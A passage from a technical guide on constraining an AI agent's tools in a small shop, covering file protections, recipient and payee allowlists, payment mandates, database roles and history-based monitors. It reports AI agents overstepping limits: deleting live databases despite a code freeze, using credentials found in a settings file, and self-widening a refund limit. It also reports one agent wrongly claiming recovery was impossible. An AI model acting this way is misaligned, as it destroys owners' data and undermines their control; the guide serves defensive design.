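A path rule can work correctly and still let an agent widen its own authority. Suppose the owner extends the `write_file` permission from the notes folder to all of `/srv/shop`, which also contains the gate's rules file. The agent proposes raising the refund limit in that file from €100 to €5,000. The gate allows the write because the path contains no links and is inside the permitted folder. Once the gate loads the new rules, it allows refunds of up to €5,000.

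Other files also have delayed effects. Commands in a shell's start-up file run whenever the shell starts, and git can run scripts in a project's folder. A harness may start any MCP servers listed in its configuration.

Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths, including the `.git` folder, shell start-up files, settings for several build tools and its own settings. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to these paths in advance, because Claude Code applies the protection before those rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode prompts the user before such a write, auto mode sends it to the classifier, and `dontAsk` mode refuses it. The mode that skips permission prompts allows it.

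Codex makes `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only inside folders that the agent can otherwise change. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. OpenAI says Codex protects `.codex` and `.agents` when they exist as folders, so a cautious user would create both before starting the agent. OpenAI also recommends extending a built-in set of permissions instead of writing one from scratch, because a new set can leave out these protections.

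Lists of protected files are denylists, so they miss any file nobody thought to include. Anthropic has since extended its list to cover, for instance, the target of a settings file that is a symbolic link. But no vendor can know that the shop's label script reads the delivery company's address from `labels.conf`. For each file the agent may write, the owner has to ask which programs read it and what they do with its contents.

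Claude Code does not protect the text files that store Claude's memory of a project, because Anthropic exempts them. No program runs these files, but the model reads them, so a false statement in one could mislead the agent in a later session. If Claude Code protected them, the agent would need approval each time it saved a memory.

The shop can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent a scoped wrapper called `save_note` instead of `write_file`. The wrapper takes a case number and the text of the note, checks that the case number contains only digits, and builds the file name itself, so the model never supplies a path. It should still open the file with `openat2`, in case somebody puts a link in the notes folder. The gate's rules should be in a folder that only the owner's account can change.

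## Rules for recipients, payees and internet domains

Path rules limit which files the shop's agent can read and change, but not where the contents go. If the agent is allowed to look up a customer's order, it can copy the customer's home address into an email, and path rules don't apply to emails.

An outbound action is any action that lets information or money leave the shop's control. Emails and refunds are obvious examples. A web request is another, because it sends the full web address to the site's server, so searching for a customer's name gives that name to the search engine. A calendar invitation usually sends its title and notes to every guest. Editing a shared document shows the change to everyone who can open it, and a chat post reaches everyone in the channel. Even reading a file can be an outbound action. Anthropic warns that when a Windows computer looks up a file on a network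 share, it can send the user's login credentials to the computer named in the path. Claude Code therefore checks such reads separately and still prompts for approval when a rule allows the reading tool.

### Who receives a message

Let $N$ be the recipients named in a call, $R$ everyone who ends up able to read the message, and $P$ the people who may read it. A gate can check that

$N \subseteq P$

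but the owner needs

$R \subseteq P$

and $R$ is often larger than $N$.

Suppose the agent also reports broken parcels to the delivery company, whose email addresses end in `@example.com`. The owner could allow one exact address, such as `claims@example.com`, or every address at that domain. Or the gate could look up the contact in a trusted record that the agent can't change, such as the delivery contract. The table shows how each rule treats five messages, with the equivalent rules for a chat channel in the third row.

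| Situation | Exact address | Organisation's domain | Trusted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved recipient's mailbox forwards everything to an outside account | permits | permits | permits |
| A group address at the company has outside members | permits if listed | permits | permits if on record |
| A shared chat channel has a guest from another firm | permits if the channel is listed | permits if the company runs the channel | permits if the channel is on record |
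| The call copies in another employee of the company | refuses | permits | refuses |
| The call copies in a stranger | refuses | refuses | refuses |

None of the rules can detect forwarding, because it happens in the recipient's mail system after the message has left. The shop can look up the members of its own groups but usually not the members of another company's groups, so individual addresses are safer for anything confidential. Just before posting to a chat channel, the harness can fetch the member list and refuse to post if it includes a guest. This check doesn't cover people who join later, who can read earlier messages in many chat services.

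The gate can refuse the calls in the last two rows only if it checks every recipient, including those in the copy fields. Claude Code's rules for single arguments don't match values inside lists, so if a tool takes its recipients as a list, the owner would need a hook or a gateway to check them.

Domain rules suit a company that controls its own addresses. They do not work for customers, because allowing one customer's mail provider allows everyone with an account there. A list of exact addresses would need a new entry for every sale. The trusted record is therefore the best choice for customers, and the shop already has one in its order database.

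### The customer on the open order

The owner decides that the agent may email only the customer on the open order. Her developer writes the check:

```python
def may_send(case_id, args):
    # The harness supplies case_id, not the model
    order = orders.get(cases.get(case_id).order_id)
    return (order.is_open
            and set(args) == {"to", "subject", "body"}
            and args["to"] == order.customer_email)
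```

The second condition rejects any extra argument, such as a copy field. The third compares the whole recipient field, so two addresses in one string also fail. The harness has to take the case number from the case it is working on, because a model that could choose the number could reach any customer with an open order. The software that opens cases must also link each one to the right order.

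| Email | Decision |
|---|---|
| The case notes, to an outside address that an injected instruction supplied | refuse |
| Order details, to a stranger who quoted a customer's order number | refuse |
| A reply to the customer, with a stranger copied in | refuse |
| Another customer's home address, to the customer on the order | **permit** |
| The shop's purchase prices, to the customer on the order | **permit** |
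| A correct reply, to an address the customer mistyped when ordering | **permit** |

The rule stops leaks to the wrong person, including the one in the to-do list attack, but the agent can still send the wrong content to an allowed recipient. To prevent that, the shop would have to track which data goes into each message or use a wrapper such as `send_receipt`, which takes all its text from one order. The owner can reduce mistyped addresses by having customers confirm their address when they order.

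The rule also blocks some useful replies. For example, someone who asks whether a lid fits before buying a teapot has no order, so the agent can't answer. The owner could allow replies to such senders, provided the harness withholds `query_orders` and the case notes. The agent would then have no customer data to reveal except what the sender had written.

### Matching web addresses

Most web rules compare the host name, the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as `api.example.com`. Claude Code's rules for its web-fetching tool ignore capital letters and a final dot, and they treat subdomains as separate hosts:

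| Host | Rule `example.com` | Rule `*.example.com` | Rule `example.*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | match | no match | match |
| `api.example.com` | no match | match | no match |
| `a.b.example.com` | no match | match | no match |
| `example.org` | no match | no match | match |

In the last rule, `*` can't match a dot, which limits how many unrelated sites the rule covers. But `example.org` and `example.com` may belong to different companies, so listing each host is safer.

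A domain rule for this tool also changes the sandbox's network list. If a user allows the tool to fetch from `example.com`, sandboxed shell commands can contact that host too. A rule that allows the whole tool without naming a domain does not change the list. The sandbox's list matters more than any pattern for a download program, because restricting network commands by their text is unreliable.

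A server can answer a request with a redirect to another address, which many programs follow automatically. If the gate checked only the first address, the program could reach a host that the owner never allowed. A fetching tool should therefore stop at each redirect and submit the new address to the gate. A network proxy checks a redirect to a different host like any other connection, because the program has to request a new one.

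On an encrypted connection, a proxy can normally see only the host name and port, which the program gives when it asks to connect, and the amount and timing of the data. It can't read the rest of the web address, the text that the program sends, or the reply. To read those, the proxy has to present its own certificate, which the agent's computer must trust, decrypt the traffic, and open a second encrypted connection to the site. This also lets the proxy read passwords, and it breaks programs that accept only the site's own certificate. A harness with its own fetching tool can see the whole address without decrypting traffic, because it receives the address before encryption.

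### An allowed domain can host anyone's content

A host name identifies a site, but many sites let anyone open an account and publish files, forms or documents. A rule that allows the shop's file-storage provider may therefore also allow a stranger's folder there. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, records that Claude Code had pre-approved an entire site where anyone can publish. This could have let private data leak out until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

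This limit applies even if host matching works perfectly. The gate checks that the host in a web address is on the list, but the owner wants to limit the agent to content and accounts controlled by trusted people or companies. Host matching achieves this only if one trusted party controls everything on the host.

Some providers give each customer a separate host name, which the owner can allowlist instead of the shared one. Otherwise, a gate that receives the full URL can allow only URLs that contain the shop's account identifier. For uploads, a gateway can remove any login from the request and attach the shop's own, much as Anthropic's proxy does for git. This works only if the shop's login cannot write to other people's accounts. Restricting the agent to reading pages is a weaker remedy, because the URL of each request still carries information out.

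The shop's agent needs the web only to check deliveries. A scoped wrapper called `track_parcel` could take an order number, look up the tracking number and build the web address. The model would never write an address, and the owner could block all the agent's other web access.

### A payee's name and account

The model cannot choose who receives a refund to the original payment method. But suppose the owner lets the agent pay suppliers by bank transfer, and an email that appears to come from Harbour Ceramics, a regular supplier, gives new bank details. If her allowlist contains only the name "Harbour Ceramics", the rule will allow a payment to the new account. The bank uses the account details to route the money, so the rule has to list the account as well as the name.

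In the UK, banks can check whether a payee's name matches the account details through a service called Confirmation of Payee. Before a customer sets up a new payment, their bank sends the payee's name, sort code (which identifies the bank or branch) and account number to be compared with the details held on the account. Pay.UK, which runs the service, lists four possible results in its *FAQs*. The last column gives a suitable response for a gate to each result.

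| Result | Meaning | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Continue with the other checks |
| Close match | The name is similar, and the payer learns the actual one | Ask the owner |
| No match | The name is wrong | Refuse, and tell the owner |
| Unavailable | For example, the check timed out or the account doesn't exist | Refuse until somebody has checked |

The service now covers nearly all British banks. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) found that over 99% of the organisations that start payments on the UK's main system for instant transfers offered the check. According to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report* (2026), more than 330 organisations were using it, and they made over 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025.

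In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the regulator reported fewer accidentally misdirected payments and "some evidence" that the checks had slowed the growth of some scams, based partly on anecdotes from banks. At one institution using a similar service in Australia, customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result, CFOtech Australia reports. More than 10,000 of these payments were to accounts on a financial-crime list. The other 98% or so may have included typing errors and scams that nobody had yet reported, so the total doesn't measure how much fraud the warnings prevented.

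The service only warns payers. HSBC's *Confirmation of Payee* notes that they can go ahead without a match. An agent could do the same, so the harness has to use the result to decide whether to allow the payment. On a close match, the service shows the payer the account holder's real name, and the payer can try again with it. A model that copied that name into a second request would get a full match, so the gate should take the supplier's name from the owner's records. Honest suppliers will sometimes fail the check because, as UK Finance points out, a business's account name may differ from its trading name.

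A match also doesn't establish that the shop owes the payee money. A swindler who gives a real name and the matching account passes the check. Pay.UK adds that banks might not repeat the check for existing payees, so a match shows only that the name and account matched on the day of the check.

### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to pay. Tying consent to one payment is older than agents, and some payment rules already require "dynamic linking", which AP2's *Glossary* describes as connecting the payer's authentication to details such as the amount and payee.

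AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, came from Google. It covers purchases, so the shop would meet it as a seller. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy the €38.50 teapot. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps for a customer who is present:

1. The shop signs a description of the purchase, called the checkout.
2. The shopping agent prepares two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and passes them to a "Trusted Surface". This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved.
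3. The customer reads the details there and approves them, which produces the signed mandates.
4. The credential provider, which holds the customer's payment details, verifies the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for that purchase.

AP2's payment mandate specifies the payee, the amount and the payment method. It also contains a hash of the signed checkout, a value that changes if anyone alters the purchase. AP2 requires deterministic code for every verification and treats the agent as a possible attacker.

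A version that Google announced in April 2026 added payments with no user present, as Nawrocki (2026) reported. The customer first signs an "open" mandate, which sets limits and contains the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include a list of payees $P$ and a range of amounts from $m$ to $M$. For a closed mandate with payee $p$, amount $a$ and fingerprint $t$, and a signed checkout $k$, the checks include

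$p \in P, \quad m \le a \le M, \quad t = H(k)$

where $H$ computes the fingerprint. If the customer allows only this shop and at most €40, the teapot passes. It fails if the price rises to €45 or if the agent chooses another seller. A separate budget can limit the total over several purchases, but somebody has to record what the agent has already spent.

The AP2 draft defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If two companies read the unit differently, a limit could be a hundred times too high. The draft identifies the payee by a merchant's identifier and name, with an optional website, so the payment companies must still match that merchant to the right bank account. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate before it receives a rejection of the first. Because this rule applies to the agent, the credential provider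 would need its own record of used mandates to enforce it.

Agent payments have no settled standard yet. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the UCP protocol for online shopping, applies the mandates only if both the business and the platform support them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, is developing specifications from AP2 and a related design by Mastercard. EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for payment cards, published a separate draft framework in September.

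The shop's owner can still use the method for large refunds. Her approval page should run on ordinary code and take the order number and amount from the proposed call, not from the agent's summary. The gateway should then accept her approval once, and only for that order and amount.

### Who may add a recipient

An agent that can add entries to its own allowlist can reach anyone in two calls, one to add the recipient and one to send the message or money. A record rule has the same weakness if the agent can edit the record. Suppose the shop gave its agent a tool for updating customers' contact details. An injected instruction could make the agent change the email address on an order, and `may_send` would then approve the new address. Customers should change their email address on a page that requires login, and the shop should send a notice to the old address.

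The agent can still propose an addition to the allowlist, as long as somebody else decides whether to accept it. When Claude Code asks to fetch from a new site, the user can choose not to be asked again. Claude Code then saves a rule allowing that domain, and the rule usually applies to every later session in that project. The user decides, but the agent chooses the site and when to ask, and approving one page allows fetches from the whole domain.

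Payees need stricter treatment, because each new one can also raise the total an agent can spend. Dakota's developer documentation describes payment mandates in which every payee has a separate budget. An agent with three suppliers at €500 a month each can spend €1,500 a month, and adding a fourth raises this to €2,000. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only from a recognised signer, and only if the mandate has an overall limit on the amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee doesn't require an overall limit, because it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

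The shop's owner should keep the supplier list where the agent can't write to it. When an email gives new bank details for a supplier, the agent can show her the request. She should then phone the supplier on a number she already has, because the email may be from a fraudster who put their own number in it.

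## Rules for database access

The shop's `query_orders` tool takes one argument, a query that the model writes in SQL, the standard language for databases. A query can read one order, copy every customer's address or delete a whole table, so permission to call the tool does little to limit what the model can do. The owner can restrict the queries in two ways. A program can inspect the text of each query before it reaches the database, as a gate does with shell commands. Or the tool can connect through an account with few rights, so that the database rejects any query those rights don't cover. The examples below use PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

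### A role for the support agent

PostgreSQL calls an account a role. Unless somebody has opened a table to everyone, a new role can't read it without a grant, which is a permission for a particular operation. The owner wants the agent to read the current customer's orders, without the card details:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

-- Columns the agent may read, with no card details
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, items, status, total_eur)
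  ON orders TO support_agent;

-- The harness writes the current customer's number here
CREATE TABLE current_case (customer_id text);
GRANT SELECT ON current_case TO support_agent;

-- Rows the agent may read
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY open_case ON orders FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = (SELECT c.customer_id FROM current_case c));

-- No changes by default
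ALTER ROLE support_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

Suppose the harness has opened a case for customer C-1182, and the model writes `SELECT order_id, status FROM orders`. PostgreSQL checks that the role may read those columns, adds the policy's condition to the query, and returns only C-1182's orders, even though the model's query doesn't mention the customer. If the harness has recorded no customer, no row meets the condition, and the result is empty.

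`SELECT *` fails because `*` includes the card columns. A query that searches by card number also fails, because PostgreSQL requires permission for every column a query uses, even one it doesn't return.

Grants only add access. If the owner had first granted the whole table, revoking the card columns afterwards would change nothing. Row policies also add up by default. Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)* explains that PostgreSQL combines several policies for the same command with "or", so a second policy can only reveal more rows. For the opposite effect, PostgreSQL has restrictive policies, all of which a row must satisfy. With ordinary policies $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and restrictive ones $R_1, R_2, \dots$, the visible rows are

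$(P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots) \cap R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots$

A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. The table's owner could create a view with only the permitted columns and grant the agent access to it instead of to `orders`. By default, a view reads the table with the view owner's rights. If the view's owner also owns the table, the row policy usually doesn't apply, and the agent can read every customer's orders through the view. Since version 15, setting the `security_invoker` option makes a view use the caller's rights instead.

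The last line of the example makes the agent's transactions read-only by default, so PostgreSQL rejects commands that change ordinary tables. The role can switch this setting off, so the setting protects against mistakes but doesn't replace permissions. The main safeguard against the agent changing an order is that its role doesn't have permission to do so.

### Owner accounts and shared accounts

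All of this fails if the tool connects with the wrong account. According to PostgreSQL's manual, row policies never apply to superusers, who are the database's administrators, or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. They normally don't apply to the table's owner either, unless `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` is set. The manual applies this setting only to owners, although Bytebase's guide suggests that it also covers superusers. Even then, an agent connected as the owner could remove the restriction, because only the owner can turn row security on or off.

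The mistake is easy to make because the owner's account is often the most readily available. The sample connection addresses in Replit's *Development and production databases*, for instance, use an account named `neondb_owner`. The mistake is also easy to miss because queries still work, though their results contain too much. The shop's owner can check for it by logging in as the agent and requesting another customer's order.

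The agent also must not find an account with more privileges on its own. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a coding agent that erased the company's live database. The agent had found the database's address and password in a settings file in the working folder and used them without being told to.

The one-row `current_case` table works while the agent handles one case at a time. If it handles several at once through the same account, the database can't match each query to a customer. Bytebase shows a common solution where the application stores the user's number as a setting on the connection and the policy reads it from there. But the account can change that setting, so it isn't trusted state if the model writes its own SQL. Applications also reuse connections, so the next query may run with the previous customer's number unless the harness limits the setting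 to one transaction.

A separate login for each open case is safer. The harness keeps a table linking logins to customers, and the policy looks up `session_user` in it. This is the name the connection logged in with, and only a superuser can change it. The database log then also records which case each query belonged to, instead of listing every query under one account name.

### Rules that inspect the SQL

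A statement rule needs a parser, which turns a query's text into a structure showing the type of statement and the tables, columns and functions it names. Searching the text for the word `DELETE` instead would also block a harmless query for orders whose notes contain that word.

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, use a parser to list the permissions a query needs, each consisting of a table, a column and an operation. If $N(q)$ is the set that query $q$ needs and $\Pi_r$ is the set that role $r$ has, the query complies when

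$N(q) \subseteq \Pi_r$

The parser has to examine every clause, because a query can use a column in a filter, sort or join without returning it. This check does the same job as column grants in the database, but adds the risk that the parser and the database interpret a query differently.

Other statement rules can set limits that grants can't. A grant to delete from a table covers any number of rows. A statement rule can permit only certain types of statement, require a condition on updates and deletions, or cap the number of rows. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes such rules in version 8 of Prisma, a database tool. Prisma can reject updates and deletions that have no condition, reject any change on a connection marked read-only, and stop a query that exceeds a limit, such as 10,000 rows.

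Suppose the owner's gate accepts one statement at a time, which must be a `SELECT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. An `UPDATE` or `DELETE` must include a condition, and no query may return more than 100 rows. The table compares this gate with the `support_agent` role on three queries.

| Query | Statement rules | `support_agent` role |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT cancel_order('A-20417')` | **permit** | refuse, if the function changes a table |
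| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE ordered_on < '2061-01-01'` | **permit** | refuse |
| `SELECT status FROM orders; DROP TABLE orders` | refuse | refuse |

The first query calls a function stored in the database. To the parser it is a `SELECT`, although the function cancels an order. The gate would need an allowlist of functions to catch it. In PostgreSQL, a function normally runs with the caller's rights, so this one fails for the agent. But its author can make it run with its owner's rights instead, and by default every role may call a new function. The read-only setting would still block a change to the orders table, though it wouldn't stop a function that cancels the delivery by contacting another company. The owner should withdraw the general right to call such functions:

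```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION cancel_order(text) FROM PUBLIC;
```

The second query was supposed to delete orders from before 2016, but the model swapped two digits in the year. The statement has a condition, as the rule requires, but every order matches it. The cap doesn't help because it limits the rows that a query returns, and a deletion may return none. A better way to cap deletions is to run each one inside a transaction, count the affected rows and roll it back if there are too many.

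The third query contains two statements. A check of only the first word would let it through, but a parser finds both statements, so the gate refuses it. PostgreSQL checks permissions for each statement separately, so the role can't drop the table even if the query reaches the database.

Permissions are therefore better for setting firm limits. They apply to whatever the database does, including operations inside functions and views whose definitions a parser outside the database doesn't have. Statement rules are also useful when an agent needs to change data, because an account with permission to delete old orders can also delete too many.

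### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings, according to SaaStr. On the ninth day, after some queries came back empty, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

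In *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, Tianzhou (2026), whose company Bytebase sells database controls, identifies the command as `npm run db:push`, which can drop and recreate tables. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. LatestLY reproduces posts in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable".

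The freeze existed only in instructions to the model. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner, the owner of its schema (the group of tables that contains it), or a superuser can drop the table, and this right can't be granted separately. The command would have failed if the agent had used a role that owned nothing in the live database and had no right to delete or empty tables.

SaaStr's development work and live data shared one database. An agent that builds an app has to create and change tables, so an account strict enough to protect the live data would have stopped the work. Permissions could help only once the databases were separate, and Replit began separating them within days. According to its documentation, the agent can now access live data only through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. Structural changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app and approves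 them. Publishing copies row policies but not grants, so a developer who relies on both has to recreate the grants in the live database.

A similar deletion occurred on July 28, 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 erased all 22 tables of a personal project's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do so, older versions of Prisma empty a "shadow" database and rebuild the structure there, and the agent had given the live database's address as the shadow. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the losses included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and that the developer could recover most of the content.

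A rule against commands containing "drop" or "reset" would have missed this command, whose name suggests that it only makes a comparison. People misread it too. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) is a developer's account of typing the same command with the same result. A database role without ownership would have prevented both incidents. Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database, but Madden, who works for Prisma, concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the live database password from opening its own connection.

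Database permissions cannot stop an agent from deleting a database through the hosting provider. The founder of the software company PocketOS wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent sent the hosting provider a single request that deleted the underlying storage. No SQL ran, so neither a statement rule nor a database role could have prevented the deletion. An agent's hosting credentials need the same restrictions as its database account, and at least one backup should be inaccessible with either.

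### How often models exceed their permissions

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Fei and Yang, 2025) points out that developers of systems that turn questions into SQL generally assume the database will check the query later. Fei and Yang tested whether models could follow the permissions themselves. They took three existing sets of database questions, used a language model to invent plausible job roles for each database, and had four people review the roles. Combining questions with roles gave 21,502 test cases. In each case, the model received the question, the database's structure and a list of what the role could access, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

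The table shows the share of requests on which each of four models from 2025 broke the rules. Spider is the easiest set and LiveSQLBench the hardest.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The last model is a small one trained specifically to write SQL, and it answered ordinary questions on Spider more accurately than GPT-5. Skill at writing queries evidently doesn't keep a model from violating access rules. Violations also became more common as queries joined more tables.

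These figures overstate the leaks. They include cases where the model should have refused but instead wrote a query using only permitted columns, which gives a wrong answer but exposes nothing. For GPT-5 mini on BIRD, these were about two thirds of the violations. Newer models may also do better. But a failure rate of a few percent is far too high if the model is the only protection for customers' card details.

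Leaving forbidden columns out of the prompt did not reliably reduce violations. On BIRD, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder's violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1%, but GPT-5 mini's rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. A model can guess that a customer table has a column called `email`, whereas it couldn't choose the hidden tools in Uppala's tests.

Fei and Yang further trained a small SQL model on examples of permitted queries and refusals. Its violations on Spider fell from 50.4% to 5.6%, but it went from no wrongful refusals to wrongly refusing 20.4% of all requests.

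Fei and Yang are concerned that a blocked query leaves the user without an answer when a permitted query or a clear refusal might have helped. They don't propose replacing the database's checks with a model's judgment, so the prompt can state the permissions while the database enforces them, as with the refund limit.

As with Millstone and colleagues' gateway, a model can still infer restricted data from data it is allowed to read. In Fei and Yang's example, an analyst who may read hourly wages and hours worked can calculate salaries. Fei and Yang leave such cases out of their test.

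### Fixed queries

The shop can also stop the model from writing SQL. Its developer writes the few queries the agent needs and leaves placeholders for the values:

```python
def order_status(order_id):
    # The harness supplies case, not the model
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT items, status FROM orders "
        "WHERE order_id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
        (order_id, case.customer_id),
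    ).fetchone()
```

This is a scoped wrapper around the database. The values in a parameterised query of this kind can't alter the statement, so if an order number contains SQL, the database looks for an order with that number and finds none. The model can't add a deletion, call a function or choose other columns.

| | Free SQL | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the agent can answer | Any that the data and permissions allow | Those the developer foresaw |
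| What the model can get wrong | Tables, columns, conditions, type of statement | The choice of query and its values |
| What somebody has to maintain | Permissions, and perhaps statement rules | One query for each kind of question |

Free-form SQL suits an analyst's assistant, which has to answer questions nobody has asked before. The assistant should connect through a restricted role, preferably to a read replica. The shop's agent mostly answers questions about where a parcel is and what an order contained, so a few fixed queries are enough, and the owner can look up the answer to an occasional unusual question herself.

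She should still run the fixed queries under the `support_agent` role, so that the row policy supplies the condition on `customer_id` if the developer forgets it in a new query. Fixed queries also let the shop use one shared account instead of a separate login for every case. A model that can't write SQL can't change the connection's settings, so the harness can store the customer's number there for each transaction.

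## Harm from sequences of permitted actions

A restricted database role limits what the shop's agent can read, but not what it does with the results. Most of the rules so far check one tool call at a time, and a series of calls can do harm in three ways even if the rules allow each call.

| Kind | Example | What the gate has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Five refunds of €90 to one customer, each under the €100 limit | The total so far |
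| Flow | Reading a secret, then sending a message | What the agent has read |
| Construction | Writing a file, then running it | Which files the agent has written |

The refunds can pass even the check against payment records. Suppose the customer has five orders, each worth more than €90, and reports that all five parcels arrived broken. The shop refunds €90 for each order, €450 in total, and no single call breaks a rule.

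To catch such cases, the gate needs a memory. If $h_{i-1}$ is its record of everything that happened before step $i$, the decision becomes

$d_i = G(c_i, R, s_i, h_{i-1})$

### Totals and sequences

Accumulation is the easiest kind to control, because the gate only has to add. Let $a$ be the proposed refund, $b$ the amount the customer has received in the past 30 days, and $L$ a limit on the total. The gate allows the refund if

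$a + b \le L$

With a limit of €200, the first two refunds of €90 pass. The third would bring the total to €270, so the gate stops it. Some customers do receive three broken parcels, so the gate should refer the third refund to the owner instead of refusing it.

Some agent toolkits already give the policy engine a history. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes how Open Policy Agent can receive all the messages and tool calls of the current run. A rule can then require approval after a certain number of writes, deny a second irreversible action, or stop an agent that has reached a spending limit. But this history covers only one run. If the customer sends five emails and each starts a new run, the total restarts at zero each time. The shop should therefore calculate $b$ from its payment records.

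To stop an agent from writing a harmful program and then running it, the gate can record which files the agent has written and block them from running until a person has reviewed them. This works only if the gate detects every way of running a file, which is difficult when the agent has access to a shell.

### What a gate with memory can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops it before a forbidden one. He modelled such a mechanism as an automaton, a machine that moves between states. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where the program may send. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the state "file read", which has no transition for sending, so it stops the program if the program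 then tries to send a message.

Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps, and $\Gamma$ the set of runs that obey the policy. A monitor can enforce the policy only if, for every run,

$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin \Gamma$

In words, a run that breaks the policy must do so at a specific step, after which no continuation $\tau$ could make the run comply. The limit on total refunds meets this condition, but "Answer every customer eventually" doesn't, because a waiting customer might still get an answer later.

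The monitor must also be able to prevent the bad step. It can't enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, for example, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines Schneider's result by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop's gate can prevent a refund but can only observe the arrival of an email.

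A policy that secrets must not influence messages fails for a different reason. Suppose the owner has flagged a customer's order for suspected fraud, and the agent answers the customer's refund request with "We'll let you know tomorrow." Whether this reveals the flag depends on what the agent would have written without it. The reply reveals nothing if every customer gets it, but it gives the flag away if the agent pays other customers at once. The gate observes only the actual run, so it can't compare the reply with what the agent would have written had the order not been flagged. Schneider concluded that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly this policy.

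A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, such as "no messages after reading a file". This prevents the leak, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. The rule also has to cover every way of sending, and Schneider warned that some of these may be hard to find.

### An early rule based on history

Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a history-based rule from finance. An analyst who advises companies must not have inside knowledge of a client's competitor. The analyst's firm therefore sorts its files by company and groups competing companies into classes. Let $H$ be the set of files the analyst has opened, $y(o)$ the company that file $o$ concerns, and $x(o)$ that company's class. The analyst may open $o$ if

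$\forall o' \in H:\ y(o') = y(o)\ \lor\ x(o') \ne x(o)$

A new analyst may open any file. After she opens Oil Company A's file, she may still open a bank's file but not Oil Company B's. If she opens B's file first, she loses access to A's instead. A fixed list of permissions can't both allow her a free first choice and enforce the restriction that follows from it.

An analyst could still copy a figure from Oil Company A's file into the bank's file, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to a company's file only if she can't read confidential material about any other company. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this rule lets each user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life.

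### FORGE's graph of events

A rule that blocks all messages after an agent reads any file treats every file alike. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a monitor with a more detailed memory. They first released it in February 2026 as PCAS. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

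FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph. It draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A tool's result depends on the call that requested it. FORGE treats anything the model writes as dependent on every message in the history the model received, because it can't tell which ones the model used. An unnecessary arrow can cause a wrongful refusal, and a missing one can hide a leak.

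The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. With shorter names, the rules in the researchers' main example are:

```
tainted(X) :- untrusted_input(X).
tainted(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), tainted(Y).

secret(X) :- sensitive_input(X).
secret(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), secret(Y).

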